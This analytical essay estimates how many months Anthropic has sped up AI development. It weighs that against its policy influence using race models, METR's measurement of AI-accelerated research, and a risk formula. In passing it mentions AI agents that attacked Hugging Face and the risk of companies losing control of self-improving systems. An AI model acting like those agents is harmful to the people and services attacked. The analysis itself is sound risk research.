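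Suppose that Anthropic does a quarter of the world's frontier research, and that other labs would have done 80% of that work if the company had never formed. Anthropic then adds about 5% to the field's research effort. Progress rises more slowly than effort, because labs duplicate each other's work and good ideas get harder to find. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of effort, three years of progress would take about one month longer without Anthropic. If other labs would have done only 40% of the work, it would take about three months longer. The share and the square root are illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on how much of the work other labs would have done. That figure could even exceed 100%, since the same researchers might have got further at OpenAI by pooling chips and results.

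### Five routes and what would have replaced them

A lab speeds up AI development most directly by prompting rivals to release their models sooner. A company with a finished model can test it for another two months or hold it back for a bigger launch, but it has less reason to wait when a competitor is about to release something similar. Without Anthropic, the same pressure might have come from Google a little later. An earlier launch also gets a model to customers sooner but doesn't necessarily speed up the research behind it.

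A lab can also speed up AI development through money and talent. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips. Without Anthropic, though, many of its customers would have bought a rival's model, and in the short run chipmakers would have sold the same chips to other buyers. Over several years this substitution offsets less of a lab's effect, because large orders lead suppliers to build more factories.

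Techniques also spread between labs through papers, through staff who change jobs, and through products that show rivals what is possible. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that improves capabilities, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. This policy limits only the spread through papers, and rivals might find the same techniques on their own within months. Publication also doesn't necessarily speed up development. In the formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs slow down if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because none of them can get ahead. In practice, labs publish only some of their findings, and publish them late, so publication mostly helps rivals catch up without removing their reason to race.

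AI now does part of the work of AI research, so a lab with better models can improve its next ones faster. Its rivals may respond by automating their own research sooner. Because those rivals have their own coding models, losing Anthropic's coding models would slow the field less than it would slow Anthropic.

Finally, competition may lead rivals to take less care, which can raise the risk even if it doesn't change when advanced AI arrives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this on people who chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and being behind led them toward the unsafe choice. If companies behave similarly, a lab does the most damage of this kind when it overtakes a rival. But the players were individuals in a game, and companies have lawyers, customers and reputations that may make them more careful. Even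 without Anthropic, OpenAI would also have faced pressure from Google, Meta and xAI.

### A model of care and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal account of this pressure. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, so more care always slows a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care, regardless of how careful the other teams were.

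The teams also have a degree of enmity. At enmity 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own. At enmity 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In a simple case, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, then a team that gives up a little care raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. That extra chance is worth more to a team that is more likely to win safely, so its value is proportional to the team's care. But giving up care also slightly raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when care equals 1/*n*.

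If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of care can't exceed its lead over the runner-up. If it did, the runner-up could win by taking no care at all. The average lead among *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Average risk if everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
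| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding a third team raises the risk by 17 or 8 percentage points, and adding a fifth raises it by 5 or 3. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on arbitrary units and assume the worst possible enmity between teams. But they illustrate two general results of *Racing to the Precipice*: the danger can increase when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other.

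Anthropic claims to care more about safety than its rivals, but in the simple case every team has the same preferences. Suppose team A has capability 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both with enmity 1. A can set its level of care at 0.3, so the risk is 70%. Now team C enters with capability 0.7. If C's enmity is also 1, A's care falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If C's enmity is 0.5, A can keep its care at 0.2 without C wanting to overtake it, and the risk is 80%. If C's enmity is a third or less, its entry doesn't raise the risk.

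The result is worse if the careful team leads. If C has a capability of 0.9, it leads A by 0.1. C can't raise its level of care above 0.1 without losing to A, so the risk of disaster is 90% however much C wants to avoid one. If C could credibly withdraw, A would win with a care level of 0.3, and C would prefer that outcome as long as its enmity was below two-thirds.

But the model leaves out most of the ways Anthropic says it helps. It assumes that care always slows a team down, although some safety methods also make a product more useful. In the model, a losing team can't teach the winner anything, and there is no government to influence. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, although several companies now sell competing AI systems. The model works better as a description of the harm that those benefits would have to outweigh, and a defender of Anthropic can fairly object to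 using it as a verdict on the company.

The model also leaves out calendar time, so it can't estimate how many months a lab speeds up AI development. Gan's model includes calendar time. It describes a race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

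| Racing labs | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third lab shortens the period by almost ten months, and the fourth by a little over three. These figures don't estimate any real lab's effect, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. In the model, each added lab also brings its own computing power, so there is no replacement effect. The figures still suggest that an extra competitor matters much less when there are already four.

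Gan also finds that when one lab holds back, its rivals slow down slightly if the prize is large compared with the rest of the industry's value, and speed up if it is small. With Gan's central numbers, a small act of restraint by one of three labs has no effect on the other two.

### Campos and Karnofsky on the months

Karnofsky's 2023 playbook recommended a successful, careful lab as one way to reduce risk. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, thought it neglected the option of not making the race worse. He argued that when a lab stays at the frontier and releases products, it puts pressure on the leading lab, which speeds up research and encourages careless releases.

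Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect and asked for a numerical estimate of its size. He expected it to be small in a field with many players, where companies would feel competitive pressure whatever any one of them did.

Campos replied that "others would have done it anyway" assumes too much certainty about the counterfactual, because one more serious player shows investors that competition is possible, and such effects are hard to calculate in advance. Campos also argued that there were few players, since almost nobody had released anything as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a simpler GPT-4. Campos guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and shortened timelines by 3 to 5 months, mostly by prompting OpenAI to release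 ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

Karnofsky thought it "a big leap" to infer from an earlier product that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, would come equally early. Campos answered that the product delay was, if anything, a lower bound on the delay to transformative AI. Campos argued that an earlier ChatGPT brought forward investment, talent and demand for chips, and that AI would then speed up AI research, so the months gained would compound.

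Karnofsky disagreed. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have kept working, and the established labs already had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4. Investment also depends partly on how capable the best models are, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without an earlier chatbot. Almost all the events that draw in money and talent would have happened before transformative AI anyway, so moving them forward by three months should bring transformative AI forward by three months at most. An earlier release also gets policymakers' attention earlier, and Karnofsky thought their response might depend even more than research does on when the hype comes.

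He is right that the three months don't compound if they are a one-off head start. If progress depends only on how capable AI already is, a field that reaches today's level three months early reaches every later level three months early, and the gap never grows. If progress also depends on something that follows the calendar, such as the construction of data centers, the gap shrinks. In Gan's equations, where computing power doubles every six months, a three-month halt to research at the start of an 18-month race delays the finish by only about 1.1 months. Campos's months would compound if Anthropic permanently raised the rate of progress, for example by causing investment that nobody would otherwise have made.

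Karnofsky also said that he had been much more negative about a careful lab in mid-2022, when he worried about this effect. After ChatGPT came out, he thought one more lab could do little further damage. A small estimate for 2023 is therefore compatible with a larger one for 2022.

### The exchange after three years

Google and xAI also released strong models, and Meta invested heavily, so OpenAI would soon have had competitors even without Anthropic. This supports Karnofsky's argument that one lab has less effect when there are many.

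The largest jump in the field's pace before 2026 also came from a rival of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures, starting around the release of reasoning models in 2024, including OpenAI's first, o1. The speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Anthropic may still have played a part, since OpenAI might have developed o1 more slowly with fewer competitors. But the speed-up fits Karnofsky's view that research breakthroughs matter more than when a chatbot is released.

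Dilution is a weaker defense for a lab in the lead. The newsletter Understanding AI compares models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed tasks of about three hours in August 2025, and GPT-5.2, released in December, managed about six. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 in February 2026. OpenAI had doubled its figure in four months, so at that pace it would have reached 12 hours around April, about two months after Anthropic did.

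Two months is a rough estimate of how far behind the public frontier would have been if Anthropic had vanished that winter and nobody had reacted. The estimate comes from one benchmark, and OpenAI may have had better unreleased models. But if OpenAI had already been hurrying because of Anthropic, the public frontier would have reached 12 hours even later than April without Anthropic.

Karnofsky's point about policymakers also has some support. The British government held its AI safety summit within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the Mythos announcement brought Representative Lori Trahan into talks on a federal bill. Officials seem to respond to what AI can visibly do. If so, they take notice when AI reaches a certain level of capability, but a law still takes as long to pass as before. If AI and political attention both come three months sooner, and the law follows after the usual delay,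 governments are no better prepared for any given model. Earlier attention can offset the harm of earlier AI, but it would have to come more than three months sooner to produce a gain.

### METR's finding about Anthropic's pace

In November 2026, METR produced the best measurement so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

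The main published evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI's own help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck ahead.

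Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable and hard for the company's critics to dismiss, because publishing evidence of acceleration might cause more of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

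The result surprised close observers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive, because experiments and training runs still need chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the pace would require them to work about 5.3 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the necessary factor at perhaps ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported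 a factor of about twelve.

METR's finding is about progress at Anthropic, not how much progress Anthropic causes. Anthropic's staff could work twice as fast and only move the frontier slightly sooner, if OpenAI was about to reach the same level. The importance of chips also makes Anthropic's contribution easier to replace, since another lab could have bought most of the same chips.

METR's figure for all developers together is 1.4 times the earlier pace. If all labs had started at the same level and pace in October 2025, and the field without Anthropic had then moved at 1.4 while Anthropic moved at 1.9, the others would need about four more months after a year to reach Anthropic's level at that point. This estimate is probably too high. The field's figure includes Anthropic's own models, and METR suggests that the difference in pace may exist because earlier scores understated Anthropic's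 models or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks. But a difference in pace would make the number of months in Campos's estimate grow over time. If both rates held, a lead of four months after one year would be about nine after two.

So Karnofsky's argument was the stronger one about 2023, but Campos's concern has become more relevant since. A minor competitor that releases a chatbot early probably does little to speed up AI development. Anthropic has become a leader that automates its own research faster than others do, which could have a larger effect.

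### Ellen's case about the years at OpenAI

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported the research program AI Safety Camp, thinks the worst acceleration happened before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and other future Anthropic founders published the scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. Amodei and his co-founder Tom Brown also helped invent the training method, based on human feedback, that later made chatbots pleasant to use.

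Ellen relies partly on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, when labs considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues suggested growing more gradually. A demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 had earlier helped win over Bill Gates, the last person at Microsoft who opposed investing in OpenAI. Google had invented the underlying technology, but its leaders would not commit to models of this size until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies waited too. Ellen concludes that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that these researchers removed most of the obstacles.

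This is a serious objection to the premise that powerful AI was coming regardless. If Google had the money, the chips and the original invention and still chose not to build a GPT-3, a rival would not have built one a few months later. Ellen's evidence is weaker on how much Amodei's group mattered within OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford also worked on scaling, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman wanted the company to grow, and Ellen acknowledges that others led much of the effort. OpenAI might have done something similar a year or two later without the future founders of Anthropic.

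One reply is that the founders did shorten timelines, but that this was for the best. Without them, the argument goes, less worried companies would have scaled up language models later on much better chips, and the change would have been more sudden. Paul Christiano, another inventor of training from human feedback, wrote of this hardware overhang that "in hindsight this effect seems like it was real". Ellen answers that the boom itself caused companies to design and build more chips, so the labs partly created the overhang. Defenders of the founders respond that chips would have improved anyway, and that earlier language models still gave people more time to study them before AI became dangerous. The disagreement depends on how many chips the world would have had without the boom, which neither side has estimated.

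The founders' years at OpenAI do not belong in an estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up AI development. GPT-3 was already available when they left, so it would exist even if Anthropic had never formed. Those years matter more for judging the founders. In 2019 they held that safety-minded researchers should get ahead and then control the release, but OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3. Someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's plan to lead carefully could reasonably count that against it.

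Ellen also criticizes Anthropic's conduct since, including a 2023 pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and an early agent that could operate a computer. But Ellen concedes that none of Anthropic's products up to late 2024 was a major advance on the state of the art, which supports a low estimate of how much the company sped up AI development in its first years.

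### What a month is worth

Speeding up AI development by a month leaves a month less for work that doesn't speed up with it. Safety researchers have less time to find out how a new kind of model fails before companies depend on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that speed threatens both careful deployment and society's ability to adapt. A month's delay usually matters little to a legislature, but it can set a bill back a year if it makes the bill miss the end of a session. A year passed between Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and his signing of SB 53.

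Gan quantifies this harm with a model in which safety knowledge grows every month, and each extra month lowers the danger of every later stage by about 8%. The extra month also adds to the time people are exposed to danger from existing AI. At the speed of three racing labs, one more month lowers the total hazard by about 6% on net, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the hazard fell by the same proportion from a starting risk of 10%, that risk would fall to about 9.4%.

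These months fall in the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists. Gan places three-quarters of the risk in the final three of the 18 months, so time saved late in the race adds far more risk than time saved early. A month that Anthropic saved in 2023 probably added much less risk than a month it might save in 2027 would.

Developing AI earlier could also make it safer. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge did not grow over time, a slower race would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would do better to hurry. An early start may also make the later stages of development more gradual by reducing the hardware overhang.

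Much of this disagreement depends on what limits safety research. If researchers mainly need better models to study, then a model that arrives a month early lets them start a month early, and the acceleration does little harm. Anthropic's original case for working at the frontier assumed something like this. If they mainly need years of thought, trained people and new institutions, they lose a month of preparation. Both are surely true to some extent. But the argument that research needs frontier models applied best when models were too weak to be dangerous, and it gets weaker as AI's contribution to its own development shortens the time between model generations. The leaders of the largest labs, including Amodei, have called for slower development, which suggests that they now think an extra month would be valuable.

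### Ranges for the estimate

The table gives risk as a share of the total risk of an AI catastrophe, the same unit used for the value of rules. A positive number means the lab increases the risk. "Inferred" means the range is derived from data using assumptions that could be wrong.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.3 to 3 times | Measured on benchmarks, with some judgment |
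| Months gained by the end of 2026 because Anthropic exists | 0 to 6, most likely about 2 | Inferred |
| Further months gained for each year Anthropic leads instead of following closely | 0 to 4 | Inferred |
| Risk per month gained before AI does most AI research | −0.5% to +2% | Guessed |
| Risk per month gained after that | −1% to +6% | Guessed, with the top taken from Gan's model |
| Less care by rivals because Anthropic exists | −2% to +5% | Guessed |

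The range for months gained so far covers the two-month lead in early 2026, the four months implied by METR's figures, and some extra for rivals that sped up. It starts at zero because other labs might have used the same people and chips equally well. The range for further months should be lower for a lab that would be close behind anyway, and higher if the gap between Anthropic and other labs in METR's figures is real and persists.

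The estimate of how much risk is added by losing a month early on is based on a guess that an extra year of preparation would remove about a tenth of the risk, or a little under 1% a month. A lower number makes sense for people who think safety research has achieved almost nothing so far, or who find the hardware overhang argument convincing.

The last row has the least evidence behind it. In the race model, adding a fifth team raises the risk of disaster by 4% to 7% of its previous level, assuming the teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. Real companies are less hostile, so 5% is a generous upper limit. The range includes negative values to allow for the possibility that Amodei's race to the top reduces the risk. However, OpenAI loosened its safety policy in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which both suggest that competition makes labs less careful. Neither change shows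 how much of the pressure on OpenAI came from Anthropic.

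## Combining the two estimates, with a worked example

Comparing a law that became five percentage points more likely with a model that arrived two months sooner requires converting both into changes in the same quantity. The obvious choice is the probability of an AI catastrophe. The estimates for rules and for acceleration are shares of this total risk, so if the total is 10%, an estimate of 1% means 0.1 percentage points.

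### The formula

The comparison needs seven numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Difference made: how much likelier the rule is because of the lab | Probability |
| *r* | Risk that the rule removes | Percentage points |
| *q* | Chance that the rule displaces a stronger one | Probability |
| *s* | Extra risk that the stronger rule would have removed | Percentage points |
| *t* | Acceleration | Months |
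| *h* | Risk added by each month of acceleration | Percentage points per month |
| *k* | Risk added because rivals take less care | Percentage points |

The benefit is the difference the lab made multiplied by the rule's value, discounted for displacement. The total harm is the harm from acceleration plus the harm from less careful rivals.

- Benefit = *a* × (*r* − *q* × *s*)
- Cost = *t* × *h* + *k*
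- Net effect = benefit − cost
- Break-even acceleration = (benefit − *k*) / *h*

Break-even acceleration is the number of months at which the harm equals the policy benefit. It is useful because nobody can observe how much a lab has sped up AI development, but someone who can't settle on a figure for *t* may still be confident that it is above or below the break-even point. If *k* alone is larger than the benefit, the break-even figure is negative, and the harm exceeds the benefit even with no acceleration. If *h* is zero or negative, meaning that faster development does no harm, there is no break-even point.

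The estimate of harm covers everything the lab's presence does to the race, so the estimate of benefit should cover every rule the lab influenced, not only the most famous one. Adding up the rules' separate benefits gives an upper limit on the total, because their effects overlap.

People who disagree about the total risk can still agree on whether the net effect is a gain or a loss. Someone who puts the risk at 30% instead of 10%, and keeps the same proportions, should triple *r*, *s*, *h* and *k*, which triples the net effect without changing its sign.

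### Two illustrative cases

The inputs in these cases are illustrative, and neither case is an estimate for Anthropic. Both assume a total risk of 10%.

In the skeptical case, the lab makes a rule 10 percentage points more likely, and the rule would lower the risk by 0.5 points. This reduces the expected risk by 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05 points. The lab also brings AI forward by three months, and each month adds 0.1 points of risk, for a total of 0.30 points. On net, the lab raises the risk by 0.25 points. The two effects would have cancelled out if the lab had brought AI forward by only half a month.

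In the favorable case, the lab raises the probability of a much stronger rule by 30 percentage points. The rule would lower the risk by two points, so the expected benefit is 0.60 points. The lab brings AI forward by only one month, which raises the risk by 0.10 points. The net benefit is 0.50 points, and the harm would equal the benefit if the lab brought AI forward by six months.

Neither case accounts for displacement or careless rivals. Suppose the favorable case also has a 25% chance that the rule displaces a stronger one worth two more points, and that rivals' lower standards add 0.2 points of risk. The benefit falls to 0.30 × (2 − 0.5), or 0.45 points, and the added risk rises to 0.30 points.

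| | Skeptical | Favorable | Favorable, with displacement and careless rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *r* | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| *q* | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| *s* | – | – | 2 |
| *t* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *h* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *k* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Benefit | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Cost | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Net effect | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| Break-even acceleration | 0.5 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |

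The adjusted result may still be too high. The formula assumes that the stronger rule would have added only *s*. If the stronger rule would also have included all the duties of the weaker one, displacing it loses *r* + *s*, and the net effect in the last column is zero.

The skeptical and favorable cases differ in only three inputs, *a*, *r* and *t*. The skeptic's result stays negative if any one of them moves to its favorable value, but turns positive if any two do. So a defender can't make the case by winning the argument about acceleration alone, or by showing only that the rule is a good one. Once the favorable case includes displacement and careless rivals, a single skeptical value for *a*, *r* or *t* makes its result negative.

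### How the inputs compare with the evidence

The next table changes one input at a time from the adjusted favorable case and shows where the net effect turns negative. The last column converts the available estimates into percentage points, assuming a total risk of 10%.

| Input | Value in the case | Net effect turns negative | Range the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.30 | Below 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.25 for California's disclosure duty; 0 to 0.05 for safety policies in the EU Code |
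| *r* | 2 | Below 1.5 | 0.006 to 0.3 for SB 53; 0.01 to 0.8 for the EU duties |
| *q* | 0.25 | Above 0.50 | No estimate, though New York's experience suggests it is well above zero |
| *t* | 1 | Above 2.5 | 0 to 6, most likely about 2 |
| *h* | 0.1 | Above 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.2 before AI does most AI research; −0.1 to 0.6 after that |
| *k* | 0.2 | Above 0.35 | −0.2 to 0.5 |

The favorable result depends most on the value of the rule, which is also the input furthest from the evidence. Even the skeptical case, at 0.5 points, assumes a rule worth more than the most optimistic estimate for SB 53. The ranges for *t*, *h* and *k* span the line, so reasonable people could put them on either side, but the range for *r* is entirely on the negative side.

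The existing laws therefore justify very little acceleration. With mid-range values, Anthropic's influence on California's disclosure duty is worth 0.15 × 0.04, or 0.006 points, and its influence on the EU Code is worth about 0.0025. Together they would offset about two and a half days of acceleration at 0.1 points a month. If we use the top of every range for *a* and *r* and ignore overlap, they would offset a little over a month. These durations double if a month of acceleration does half as much harm, and they don't matter if it does none.

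The policy argument for Anthropic depends mostly on laws that have not passed yet. To lower the risk by two percentage points, a rule would have to remove a fifth of the total. It could do this if it covered 80% of the dangers, led someone to notice 70% of those, and officials acted on 60% of the warnings, with 60% of the actions coming in time. A federal law with competent evaluators and real power to stop a model might do this, but no law in force comes close. Anthropic's influence on such a law would also have to be unusually large. One company normally changes a major law's chance of passing by a few percentage points, and if Anthropic raised it by five, the expected benefit would offset one month of acceleration.

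Another weakness of the favorable case is that it combines the largest influence with the least acceleration, although a lead tends to increase both. A lab with an *a* of 0.30 is more likely to have a *t* of three months than of one. At three months, the unadjusted case would be +0.30, but the adjusted one would be −0.05.

These totals are too uncertain to be read to two decimal places. The net-impact model of Anthropic on the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, shows how a precise total can rest on guesses. Multiplying guesses doesn't make them more accurate, and with seven of them in a formula, someone can adjust them to get almost any answer they want. The formula is more useful for finding out which guess an argument depends on.

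### Influence without racing

The difference made should include only influence that required building frontier models. If Anthropic's founders could have achieved a third of the company's influence from a nonprofit, *a* in the favorable case should be 0.20 instead of 0.30, which reduces the adjusted result to zero.

There is good evidence that people can have some influence on policy from outside a frontier lab. In the autumn of 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei all addressed the UN Security Council on that summer's AI incidents. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio describes the other two speeches as very similar to his. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. METR helped to develop the frontier safety policy,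 the strongest candidate for an idea that passed from the labs into law, without training any frontier models.

Some people have left Anthropic for this reason. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR. Benton thinks that politicians won't restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is going, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Independent assessors can change that, and Benton wants to show that such checks are possible.

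Defenders of the labs can reply that these outsiders have advantages others can't easily copy. Governments listen to Bengio because he helped invent modern AI, and few people who turn down a job at Anthropic could get an invitation to the Security Council. METR measured Anthropic's pace because Anthropic let METR's staff in. Bengio himself concedes that lab employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public for bringing about change.

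Some kinds of influence also seem to require a frontier model, such as telling legislators from experience that a company can comply with a law, or showing them what the latest models can do. But the model that alarms a legislator doesn't have to be Anthropic's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were OpenAI's. Without Anthropic, there would still have been frightening models, though perhaps fewer companies willing to describe them candidly.

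A lab slightly behind the leader is a closer substitute than a nonprofit, because it would keep its technical staff, its models and its standing as a regulated company. Suppose it kept 80% of the leader's influence. In the favorable case, leading would then add only 0.06 to *a*, which is worth 0.12 points, enough to offset 1.2 months of acceleration. Leading could cause anywhere from zero to four months of acceleration for each year it lasts. The 80% is a guess, but it would have to be far lower for policy influence alone to be a strong reason to lead.

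Rivals may also have become better advocates than the argument assumes. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in 2026, points to OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses. These figures measure how well a model predicts text and are among the labs' most closely guarded. Companies that want to slow down together could use them to agree on a pace. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anybody would reciprocate, but acknowledges that it may also suit OpenAI if a limit based on that measure would favor the company. Whatever its motive, if OpenAI now pushes for coordination on its own, Anthropic's presence makes less difference to whether it happens.

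### Acceleration that has already happened

A lab deciding what to do next can't undo the months it has already taken, so in the skeptical case, if all three months are in the past, they don't count against continuing. The same applies to past benefits, though defenders mention this less often. SB 53 is already law and would remain so if Anthropic closed tomorrow, so it isn't a reason for the company to continue.

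This is why a person can regret that Anthropic was founded and still want it to continue. Zarkesh finds the company's net impact hard to justify, but writes that it is now in "an extraordinary position" to influence how AI develops. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with current knowledge. But he thinks it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the actual world.

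One objection to that last step is that a lab should follow the policy it would want every lab to follow, as in a prisoner's dilemma where all the players reason alike. Carlsmith answers that some of the racers say openly that they will keep racing whatever anyone else does. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's, so its restraint would not bring about theirs. He still thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would do so.

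Even if we set aside the past because it can't be undone, another month of acceleration could add up to 0.6 points of risk once AI does most AI research, if Gan's model is right about the final stretch. A single month at that upper limit would cancel the entire 0.60-point benefit in the favorable case. There is some reason to expect Anthropic to cause fewer months of acceleration than before, since Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

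A lab's past conduct is also still evidence of what it will do next. Zarkesh describes a company that at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. If each step seemed reasonable at the time because the previous one could not be reversed, we should be suspicious of a forecast that the company will cause little further acceleration. A lab also has less reason to avoid accelerating the race by another month if it expects everyone to forgive the acceleration it has already caused.

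### Benefits and harms outside policy

A lab might also reduce risk in ways other than influencing policy, so a negative result here doesn't settle whether Anthropic has made the world safer. In the skeptical case, the company's other benefits would need to remove at least 0.25 points of risk, or 2.5% of the total, to make up for the shortfall.

Carlsmith's list of those possible benefits includes alignment research on frontier models, published demonstrations of alarming behavior, good industry norms, and a timely shift of the company's AI systems to safety research. If AI will soon do most research, it could matter a great deal whether the lab with the best AI systems spends a quarter of their research time on safety or a fiftieth. But Carlsmith is wary of any story in which Anthropic does such things even though they would cripple its business, and a large shift away from commercial work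 could easily do that.

There are other harms to count. Zarkesh says that Anthropic has sped up Chinese AI through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A more serious charge in the letter is that the company's hostile view of both China and its American competitors has held back cooperation. If so, the estimate of the policy benefit may need correcting too, because making an international agreement less likely could do more harm than helping to pass a state law does good. Carlsmith adds that Anthropic employs so many of the people who worry about AI safety that it may be leaving too few for governments and nonprofits.

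These items are harder to estimate than a law, because there is no statute to read and there are no votes to count. They can also interfere with each other, as Leicht thinks advocacy and warnings do.

### Whether good rules can make up for imposed risk

A positive result would not satisfy everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives". The complaint is that the labs put billions of people at risk without their consent. Carlsmith, who has taken a job at Anthropic, agrees that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

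Philosophers have discussed a similar question, which they call moral offsetting. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster imagines a man called Jeff who thinks that eating meat harms animals but starts to eat it anyway. Each year he gives an animal charity $200 more than he otherwise would, which prevents as much harm as his diet causes. Foerster counts a good act as offsetting a harmful one only if the good act was possible without the harmful one. Jeff's donation meets this condition because he could have given the money and stayed vegetarian. If the only way to reach five people who need rescuing is to step on somebody's foot, the rescue doesn't count as offsetting, because stepping on the foot is part of the rescue.

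The seat-at-the-table argument amounts to the claim that racing is like stepping on the foot. If a lab can influence the law only by racing, the harm is necessary to achieve the good, and the question is whether the good justifies it. If the same people could have had that influence without racing, Anthropic is in Jeff's position. Much of the moral question therefore depends on whether they could have had it at a nonprofit or a lab that stays slightly behind.

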